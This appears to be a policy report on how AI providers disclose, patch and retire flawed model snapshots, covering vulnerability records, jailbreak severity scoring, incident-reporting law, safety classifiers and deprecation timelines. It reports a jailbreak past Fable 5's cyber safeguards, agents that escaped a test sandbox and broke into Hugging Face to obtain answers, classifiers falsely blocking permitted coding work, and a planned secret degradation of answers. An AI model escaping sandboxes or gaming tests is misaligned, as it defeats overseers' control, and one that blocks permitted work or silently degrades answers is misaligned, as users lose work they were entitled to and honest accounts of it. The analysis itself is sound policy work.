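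Governments may hear about a flaw before customers do. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, trained a better classifier and restored access on July 1. Anthropic has since promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, but its announcement contains no such promise to integrators. Integrators had nothing to repair in this case, but they would have needed to know if the fix had been a new snapshot.

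### What a software vulnerability record contains

Conventional software has a better system for telling companies about flaws. When someone finds a security flaw in a code library, an authorised organisation can assign the flaw a number under the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme and publish a record. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* calls for reproducible evidence, the range of affected versions and, where feasible, a fix or another way to reduce the risk. A company can use software to check these records against the libraries in its products, so it doesn't have to rely on someone remembering to notify it.

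Each part of such a record is harder to fill in for a flaw in a model's behaviour.

| Part of the record | Flaw in a code library | Flaw in a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | A list of releases | A list of snapshots, but a product's prompt can hide the flaw or bring it out |
| Evidence | Steps that reproduce the fault | A failure rate over many attempts |
| Severity | A score on an established scale | No agreed scale, and the harm depends on the product |
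| Fixed version | The first release without the fault | A snapshot in which the flaw is rarer |

Suppose a model gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers to a certain question. An engineer who repeats the question 20 times has a 98% chance of seeing no error. To be 95% confident that a repaired snapshot makes the mistake less than once in 100,000 answers, the provider would need about 300,000 answers without an error.

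Despite these difficulties, a useful record could name the snapshot, describe the questions and settings the provider tested, and give the failure rate before and after the repair. Integrators would still have to test their own prompts, but they would know what to look for.

### Whether a model's behaviour should get a CVE number

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that flaws in models generally should not get CVE numbers, which are for weaknesses that breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. NVIDIA compares a jailbroken model to a database that runs a malicious query, where the fault lies in the application that let the query through. It also argues that a record for one model would give users nothing they could act on, since any model with unrestricted access is open to such attacks. It allows a possible exception for weights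 deliberately poisoned during training, because the danger is then in a particular file.

This is convincing for weaknesses that all models share, but less so for a flaw that one snapshot has and its successor lacks. NVIDIA's own test is whether a number would help users identify and remedy a problem in a specific model. A record identifying a snapshot that gives wrong doses and naming a corrected one would do that. It would still fail the security part of the test, since a model can give a wrong dose without a security breach. That is a reason to list such flaws separately, but not to leave them unlisted.

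OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behaviour, which OpenAI wants people to report through other channels. The company also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to faults on its own servers. That makes sense when a repair on the server protects every customer, but an integrator using a flawed pinned snapshot has to change the model name to stop using it, even though the weights are on OpenAI's servers. In this respect, a pinned snapshot resembles software that customers install and have to update themselves, for which OpenAI does assign CVE numbers.

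CVE records about models themselves have been rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that its authors knew of only one as of September 2022, which described how to copy an email company's spam filter and use the copy to find ways past the original. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the CVE programme recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to issue CVE numbers, but only for bugs that their models find in certain software, so the authority does not cover dangerous behaviour in the models themselves.

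The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) gives AI flaws their own identifiers. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The database focuses on problems that arise during development and does not cover models in operation, so an integrator could not use it to check whether a snapshot is safe to keep.

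### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Integrators who receive many warnings also need to know which are urgent. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on June 30, 2026, it wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
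| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on a narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each several times as serious as the one before. Assessors can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example because a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

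A rating can therefore fall even if the model doesn't change. In the draft's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a software vulnerability, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The same criterion, capability gain, matters to the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. That suggests a low score for capability gain, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and the government had thought the researchers' report serious enough to restrict the model. An agreed scale would at least have given the parties the same questions to answer.

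The scale covers only cyberattacks and measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. It has no score for a wrong dose, excessive flattery or insecure code that a model writes for an honest programmer. For such flaws, an integrator would want to know how often the error occurs, how much harm it does and how easily a user would notice it. The provider can measure how often it occurs, but the other two depend on the product. For example, confusing grams with milligrams matters much more in a hospital than in a recipe app.

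### What the law required in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act calls integrators "downstream providers." Under *Article 53*, published online by the European Commission, a model provider must give them documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must keep it up to date. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If a provider signs the voluntary Code of Practice, integrators receive documentation within 14 days of asking, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

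A serious flaw is arguably a limitation that this documentation should include. But Article 53 doesn't expressly require the provider to send anyone a warning, and an integrator who pinned a snapshot a year ago has little reason to reread its documentation.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay". It does not mention telling integrators. The Code gives providers two days to report incidents that affect critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

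Regulators have been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Integrators can also complain to the Commission if a provider breaks the rules, as *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026) explains. They have to give their names, their reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the case. A complaint may help an integrator whose provider left a flaw out of the documentation, but it doesn't replace a prompt warning.

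California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the term is narrow. In July 2026, during an internal test, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

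OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the break-in reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices.

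Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly requires providers to warn users of an old version about a known flaw. The AI Act comes closest, by requiring providers to keep their documentation current. SB 53's reporting rule would seldom cover an ordinary flaw such as insecure code, and its reports go to the state. An integrator that wants a guaranteed warning would have to negotiate one in its contract.

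### Warnings in API responses and build checks

A provider could attach a warning to every answer from a flawed snapshot, with an identifier, a severity rating and the name of a corrected version. OpenAI already includes information about the model in its responses, in the form of a system fingerprint. The warning would reach the software using the snapshot even if the email address on the account belongs to someone who left years ago. But most programs ignore any part of a response they weren't written to read, and a gateway might remove the warning before passing the answer on. Integrators would need to have their software log the warning and alert an engineer.

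A build check can also alert integrators to a flawed model. Each time engineers prepare a new release of a product, an automated tool compares the model name in the code with a list of flawed snapshots and stops the release if the model has a serious flaw. Programmers already check code libraries this way, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends scanning libraries used to train models for known vulnerabilities. The check should also run on a schedule, because a product that nobody is updating would never trigger it. It would still miss a model chosen by a gateway or by a platform such as HubSpot's.

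The build check depends on a public list of flawed snapshots, which somebody would have to maintain. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that send reports to subscribers by tag, so that Meta, for example, could follow every report about its Llama 3.3 model. If the centres also accepted integrators as subscribers and gave each snapshot its own tag, a company could receive reports about the exact versions in its products.

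A public list is risky when the flaw is a jailbreak, because attackers can use it to choose which products to try. The provider can name the snapshot and the type of harm without describing the method, but even that may help an attacker find a target. For wrong doses or faulty code, there is usually no attacker who could exploit the information, so the provider has much less reason to delay disclosure.

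Automated warnings work best alongside email. Suppose a flawed snapshot produces 1,000 bad answers a day, spread evenly over many products, and 40% of the integrators switch after an email. That leaves 600 bad answers a day. If 30% of the remaining integrators then switch because of warnings in the responses, and 30% of those still left switch because of build checks, the number falls to 294. The true figure would probably be higher, because integrators who don't read the provider's email may not have set up their systems to show the warnings or run the checks either.

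## Repairing a pinned model without changing its weights

A warning stops bad answers only when an integrator acts on it. A provider can sometimes reduce the harm sooner, and in every product at once, by changing the software around a flawed snapshot while leaving its weights alone. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 does not have them, and the company released it only to a small number of trusted partners. Both models have the same underlying skill at breaking into computers. This kind of repair therefore limits a flaw's effects without removing the flaw, and it can fail if someone finds a way around it.

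Who can make such a repair depends on the layer it changes.

| Method | Provider, for every API customer | Integrator, for its own product |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Possible, but the new text may conflict with the integrator's own | Yes |
| Tighter tool permissions | Only for tools that run on the provider's servers | Yes |
| Classifier | Yes | Yes, but only on the text that goes in and out |
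| Rerouting to another model | Yes | Yes |
| Change to internal activity | Yes | No, unless it runs the model itself |

### Instructions and tool permissions

The easiest repair is to add an instruction to the system prompt. An integrator might tell a medical chatbot to quote the official label whenever it mentions a dose, test the instruction on saved tasks and release it the same day. Providers can do this in their own products, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce flattery in April 2025.

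An instruction makes some answers less likely but rules none out, and it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) found that telling small open models to "Generate safe responses" barely reduced toxic language. This was a weak test because the instruction was only three words long and the models were small. A longer instruction to a newer model may well work better, but it may also make the model worse at other tasks. In April 2026, for example, a request for shorter answers lowered Claude Code's scores.

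Tool permissions limit the damage a model's mistakes can cause. Because the product's own code runs the tools, an integrator can remove a tool, restrict it or require a person's approval. If a support agent wrongly grants ten refunds a day, a limit of $50 per refund caps the loss at $500 a day. These limits don't stop the model from writing harmful text, such as bad advice that a customer follows.

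### How a classifier learns what to block

Anthropic starts with a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, describing what the classifier should block and allow. It generates example conversations from the rules and trains a smaller model to score them. In use, the classifier scores the request and then the answer as the model produces it, and the software stops the exchange if the score passes a threshold that engineers have chosen.

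*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) splits the checks into two stages, which together need about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. First, a probe reads internal activity while the model writes, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. A separate classifier examines the exchange only if the probe's score is high, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines the two scores. In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

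The evidence that it also blocks more attacks is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding at most one.

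A probe trained on one model's internal activity can't simply be moved to another, so a provider that keeps ten old snapshots in service may need ten probes. Integrators can't build a probe for a commercial model because the API doesn't expose its internal activity.

### The Fable 5 update of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 with cybersecurity classifiers set to block many requests that the company considered probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more disguised attacks, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier may still reach only harmless material.

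The classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon's report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, not to techniques that nobody has reported. It is also unclear how many more harmless coding requests the update flagged. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use that the classifiers should not block, so these false alarms were mistakes by its own standard.

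Programmers got some relief later, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic said that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If a customer moves to a model with weaker safeguards, the classifier no longer screens their requests.

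### Fifty thousand false alarms a day

False alarms are common because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones will miss one harmful request and block about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful.

A false-alarm rate of 0.05%, similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues measured, would reduce the 50,000 false alarms to about 5,000. But their classifier covered weapons, and harmless programming may resemble a cyberattack more often than harmless chemistry resembles weapons work.

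As with flawed answers, the risk of a false alarm grows with each call in an agent's task. If calls are independent, a task of 200 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm when the rate per call is 0.5%, and a 9.5% chance when it is 0.05%. But the alarms are likely to cluster. Someone fixing a security bug may trigger the classifier repeatedly, while a colleague designing a web page never does.

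A lower threshold catches more attacks, but the number of harmless requests blocked for each extra attack caught rises rapidly. Suppose it lets the classifier catch 99.9% of harmful requests but raises false alarms to 2%. The provider would then block 150,000 more harmless requests a day to stop, on average, 0.9 more harmful ones. That could be worthwhile if the harmful request might help someone build a biological weapon, but it would make no sense for a filter against rude answers. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

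### What a blocked request returns

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the customer gets instead of an answer. When the new Fable 5 classifier blocked a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. API customers have to set this up themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a block arrives as a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the product's code checks only for errors, it may display an empty reply. A block can also come partway through an answer, and the code should then discard what it has received.

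An integrator can ask the API to retry blocked requests on a model Anthropic recommends for that category, or choose up to three models itself. Choosing them is safer if the integrator has to test every model its product uses. The response shows which model answered. For about an hour after a switch, the API normally sends requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute, so the integrator doesn't pay for repeated refusals.

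This works less smoothly on other companies' platforms. AWS documents the same refusals for Fable 5 on Amazon's platform, but *Fallbacks*, a guide to a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that the tool ignores the automatic retry on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Integrators on those platforms can use Anthropic's code library or write the retry themselves.

Even a working retry can fail after a classifier update. The API limits how many requests each integrator may send to each model, and it returns the refusal if the integrator has reached its limit for the substitute. If an integrator planned for 100 blocked requests an hour and a new classifier blocks 500, its product could start refusing customers' requests.

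Integrators can also reroute requests to avoid ordinary flaws. A pharmacy chatbot could send every question about doses to a different model or a pharmacist, and keep using the pinned model for questions about opening hours. This works only if the integrator can recognise the affected questions and the substitute answers them better.

### Changing a model's internal activity

A provider can also change the model's computation as it runs. One way is to add a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards or away from some trait. Another is to attach a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose, leaving the original weights unchanged.

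Arif and colleagues tested a still smaller add-on, a patch of 50 learned vectors that the software places before the user's text. The model processes these vectors like words, although they don't correspond to any. To train the patch, the researchers first had the patched model imitate a safer model's answers. They then showed it pairs of answers, one from each model, and trained it to prefer the safer answer.

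| On Llama-2-7B | Small patch | Larger add-on (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in toxicity | 69% | 73% |
| Extra running cost | 2.5% | 24% |
| Training time | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours |

The patch achieved most of the benefit for about a tenth of the extra running cost. But repairs did not combine well. When the researchers averaged a patch for toxicity with one for gender bias, the toxic output rate returned to 100%, the same as with no patch. Training a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed back in, worked better, but the rate was still 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity patch alone. A provider that fixed a new flaw every month would have to keep checking that earlier repairs still worked.

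The main experiments used open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The method also needs a safer model to learn from, and most integrators cannot use it because commercial APIs accept text but not learned vectors.

### Why flattery and insecure code are harder to filter

Developers can write a rule against requests for ransomware because the content of those requests identifies them. Excessive flattery is harder to filter because the same words, such as "This is a strong plan", can be a good answer to one user and a harmful one to another. To tell the two apart, a classifier would have to assess the plan itself. Often the flaw is that the model praises too many plans, even though no single answer is clearly wrong.

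Flattery is also far more common than attacks. Suppose 5% of the 10 million daily answers are too flattering, and a checker catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 875,000 answers a day, more than half of them by mistake, and miss 100,000 flattering ones. The provider could hardly refuse so many requests. If it sent them to a better model instead, integrators might reasonably ask why they shouldn't use that model for everything.

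Insecure code usually comes from an honest request too. Whether a line is safe may depend on another file that the classifier isn't given, and a classifier small enough to check all traffic will probably be less capable at programming than the model that wrote the line. Integrators can do better with security scanners and tests, which examine the whole program, though these catch known kinds of mistakes more reliably than new ones.

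Prompts, steering and small patches work better on diffuse flaws, such as the toxic language and gender bias that Arif and colleagues reduced, because they shift every answer slightly and don't have to target the bad ones. But this also changes answers that were fine, so a product pinned for stability would be running something close to a new version.

### Whether a pinned version may change

Anthropic's promise not to change existing models doesn't cover classifiers, and the company said that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers might change in response to feedback. By that definition, the new classifier didn't change the version, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* called the result "a new version of Fable 5". An integrator would probably also consider it a new version if its debugging tool worked before the update and received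 refusals afterwards, even though the model name in its code was the same.

Corrections can also be disruptive. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, so Fable 5 began answering many everyday questions about symptoms and lab results that had previously been rerouted to Opus 5. Users got the more capable model, but a health company that had tested its product before August with rerouting switched on had mostly tested Opus 5's answers to those questions.

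The case for changing pinned products anyway is strongest for misuse. If the 100 harmful requests a day all got through while integrators moved to a corrected snapshot over 180 days, about 9,000 would get an answer. The number could be higher, because attackers can choose the product that moves last. Most of the victims would be outsiders who never agreed to the integrator's preference for stability.

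Flattery and formatting habits mainly harm the product's own users, and the integrator is in a better position to weigh that harm against the risk of breaking something. A provider could offer a small patch for such a flaw as a setting that is off by default for pinned products. The right default is less clear for wrong drug doses. They also harm the product's own users, but a hospital's software supplier may be slow to act, and the patients don't know which version it uses.

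Providers could make compulsory changes easier for integrators to handle. Before relying on their new system, Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic to measure how often it would block a request. A provider could do the same before an ordinary update and tell each integrator how many of its requests the new classifier would have stopped. It could also date each set of safeguards and include that date in every response, so that engineers who see a sudden change can check whether the safeguards changed too. An urgent repair might leave no time for the trial, but the provider could still include the date.

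### Silent and announced changes

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it planned to weaken some answers without telling the user, to limit the model's help with building competing AI models. The model's system card, quoted in Willison (2026), lists the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (training a small add-on to the model). Anthropic expected the intervention to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

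Researchers and programmers objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision the next day. The company said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for the secrecy in the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and released sooner, with very few false alarms. An attacker who sees each refusal can keep adjusting the request until one gets through, but learns much less from a slightly worse answer.

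The same uncertainty affects honest customers. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes training a ranking model for a small travel app. If Claude gave bad advice on that work, Ready could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had applied. Customers can't report a false alarm they can't see, so the provider loses the complaints that would help it correct the classifier. Engineers looking for a real fault would also have to rule out a restriction they can't see.

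Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a broader objection. Anthropic's published principles for Claude say that it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. The hidden safeguard made Claude do the opposite without any change to that document or to Claude's training. Forethought warns that a company could use the same methods to make a model less honest about a sensitive subject, or biased towards one government, for a few selected users. It wants companies to pledge not to use such undisclosed interventions, and to publish standards for the whole system as well as the model.

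A provider can announce that a safeguard exists and mark every answer it affects while keeping the classifier's rules and threshold secret. That gives customers most of what they need, though attackers still learn which requests fail. To discourage people from testing its safeguards at scale, Anthropic began charging for some refusals. When it launched Fable 5, it did not charge for requests it refused before producing any output. By September 2026 it charged for these refusals in three categories, including biology and the development of competing models. It chose categories with few false alarms, and cybersecurity was not among them.

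## How long old versions stay in use

Changing the software around a flawed snapshot does not remove the flaw from its weights. The snapshot keeps producing bad answers until integrators stop using it or the provider shuts it down, and providers rarely set shutdown dates because of flaws. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to make room for new ones. OpenAI gave a similar reason in an email that a developer copied into *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its forum. The email said OpenAI was retiring a long list of models in 2026 "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". A corrected version can therefore be available for a year or more before anything forces an integrator to adopt it.

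### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image models and specialised variants, such as programming models, and a preview model may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It emails customers who use the model, and its API returns a shutdown date that their software can check.

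Some OpenAI customers may also be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. If the model is flawed, they keep the flaw too, and outsiders who see the model listed as shut down may assume that nobody uses it.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In the autumn of 2024, its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months for most models, and the company still gave about that much in the first half of 2025. Since August 2025, notices have ranged from 60 to 114 days, and most have been within two days of the minimum. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release.

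Google's rules for retiring models are looser. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how software projects respond to retirements, reports that Google publishes an earliest shutdown date for generally available Gemini models and promises at least two weeks' notice for previews. According to Google's changelog, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 103 days' notice and Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 11. On September 18, 2026, Google told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". On November 2, it gave users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 29 days' notice that the models would be shut down, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

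### Errors, automatic upgrades and redirects

Integrators who buy a model through a cloud platform have to follow that platform's retirement dates. Anthropic's own dates don't apply to Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and Anthropic tells customers there to check the platform's dates instead of waiting for an email.

The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. In Microsoft's June 2026 calendar, GPT-5 was due to retire on February 6, 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date of December 11, 2026. Microsoft's date for GPT-4.1, however, was three months before OpenAI's. Google has separate calendars for the Gemini API and Google Cloud. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer reported finding no shutdown date for that model on the Gemini API, but a retirement date of October 20, 2026, on Google Cloud.

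The platforms also differ in what happens to a request that names a retired model.

| Platform | How customers learn the date | A request after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Notice of six months, three months or as little as two weeks, depending on the model | Fails |
| Anthropic's API | Notice of at least 60 days | Fails with a "not found" error |
| Google's Gemini API | An earliest date for general models, two weeks' notice for previews | Fails, or gets an answer from a newer model |
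| Google Cloud | An announcement after the next stable version comes out | Usually fails with a "not found" error |
| Microsoft | A date 18 months after launch, with a notice at least 60 days before | Gets an answer from a newer model, or fails with a "gone" error |

Microsoft offers integrators three upgrade settings on most of its deployments. The product can move to a new version as soon as Microsoft makes it the default, move only when the old version retires, or never move. With the last setting, the product keeps any flaw in the old version until that version retires, and then stops working. Customers with reserved computing capacity get no automatic upgrade and have to switch versions themselves.

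Google increasingly redirects requests for older models to newer ones. On December 1, 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charging the newer model's prices. Some products may still fail, because the newer model rejects settings that the old one accepted. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and redirected its users to 3.8 Flash on October 8, 56 days later, with no earlier warning in the changelog. Developers who had specified 3.7 Flash to keep their products stable had, in effect, been using an alias, a name that can be pointed to a different model. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still available on Google Cloud in mid-November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

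A redirect moves every product off a flawed version on the same day, including products that nobody maintains. But the integrator may not have tested the new model, and if the product's logs record only the model name in the request, an engineer who investigates a bad answer months later will examine the wrong model.

### The life of one GPT-4o snapshot

The snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` shows how long these periods can be together. Products that use the alias `gpt-4o` run it too.

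| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 6, 2024 | Date of the snapshot |
| November 20, 2024 | Date of a newer GPT-4o snapshot |
| March 31, 2026 | Microsoft upgrades its Standard deployments to GPT-5.1 |
| October 1, 2026 | Microsoft's scheduled date for the remaining deployments |
| October 14, 2026 | OpenAI announces the shutdown |
| January 14, 2027 | OpenAI's shutdown date |
| October 1, 2027 | Microsoft's date for copies that customers have fine-tuned |

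By its shutdown date, the snapshot will be 891 days old, or about 29 months, and a newer GPT-4o snapshot will have existed for 785 of those days. If the newer one had corrected a serious flaw, an integrator could still have used the older one for more than two years without breaking any rule or seeing an error.

OpenAI gave 92 days' notice of the shutdown, about half of its six-month minimum, and has not published a reason. Fine-tuned copies on OpenAI's platform shut down on the same day as the original, while those on Microsoft's shut down more than eight months later. A flaw these copies inherited from the snapshot could therefore remain in use for over three years.

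Some integrators replaced the snapshot with one that was nearly as old. Before Microsoft's March deadline, the chatbot company Kore.ai posted *Action Required*, a notice that offered customers the November 2024 snapshot as one option. That option would have kept them on a familiar model, but Microsoft planned to retire it on October 1, so they would have had to move again after six months. Any flaw the two snapshots shared would have continued to affect them until then.

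### Calculating the exposure

To calculate a flawed version's exposure, let N be the number of calls per day when the corrected version comes out, f the share of calls that go wrong, and sₜ the share of those N calls that still go to the old version on day t. The exposure over T days is then

E = N × f × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

If a model receives 10 million calls a day and one in 10,000 triggers a flaw, it produces 1,000 flawed answers a day until users start switching to a corrected version. The total number of flawed answers depends on how quickly they switch.

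| Use of the old version after the fix | Flawed answers |
|---|---|
| Unchanged for 182 days, then shutdown | 182,000 |
| Steady decline to zero over 182 days | 91,000 |
| Unchanged for 60 days, then shutdown | 60,000 |
| Halves every 30 days, shutdown after 182 days | About 43,000 |
| Halves every 30 days, shutdown after 60 days | About 32,000 |

If half the remaining calls to the old version move every 30 days, a six-month period produces fewer flawed answers than a 60-day period in which nobody moves. The two periods produce the same number when that half-life is about 44 days. A provider that allows six months therefore relies on integrators to move half their calls within about six weeks, with no error to prompt them.

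All five cases assume that the provider announces the shutdown on the day it releases the correction. Each day it waits adds as many as 1,000 flawed answers. If the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o had contained such a flaw and the November snapshot had corrected it, unchanged use of the August snapshot until January 2027 would have produced 785,000 flawed answers.

The share in the formula is a share of calls, so large customers affect it most. If one company makes half of all calls and switches on the first day, exposure falls by half even if hundreds of smaller integrators have not switched. A platform can stop the old version from gaining users, as Microsoft does 12 months after launch and Google Cloud does a month before retirement.

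### Kim's study of 22,555 code changes

Providers know how calls move from one version to the next, but they don't normally publish the figures. Kim instead searched public projects on GitHub for commits (saved changes to the code) whose descriptions mentioned both a retired model or service and a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 3,933 of these concerned models or services that had already shut down.

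Two researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were migrations away from a retired model. Many of the others just updated a list of models or a document. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted for them. The adjustment raised the share of migrations that came after the shutdown date from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval, 79% to 84%).

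The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the migrations made after shutdown, 9% came within a week and 55% within three months. In the 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, so experience didn't seem to help projects meet the deadline, although they migrated sooner after the shutdown in later retirements.

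Kim found that longer notice went with fewer late migrations. The adjusted share was 89% for Anthropic's models and 66% for OpenAI's. In a regression, doubling the notice period cut the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%. The pattern is less consistent across individual retirements, as these unadjusted figures show.

| Retired model or service | Notice | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|
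| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Much of the pattern comes from the Assistants API, a service for building agents. Replacing it meant rewriting code, so integrators may have planned ahead because they had more to do. Without it, OpenAI's retirements in Kim's list average about 78%, after roughly six to eight months' notice. Anthropic's average 86%, after two to four months' notice. A full year's notice may well make a large difference, but the evidence that six months is much better than two is weak.

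Kim also examined Google's postponement of the Gemini 2.0 Flash shutdown from March 31, 2026 to June 1. Migrations continued at 23 to 29 a week from February to July, with no surge before either date or after the shutdown. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, there were 25 times as many migrations as in a typical week beforehand. Developers may not worry about a shutdown date that could move again. The timing of the postponement is uncertain, because Kim puts it in early March but Google's changelog entry for February 18 already gives the June date.

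### What broke, and what stayed hidden

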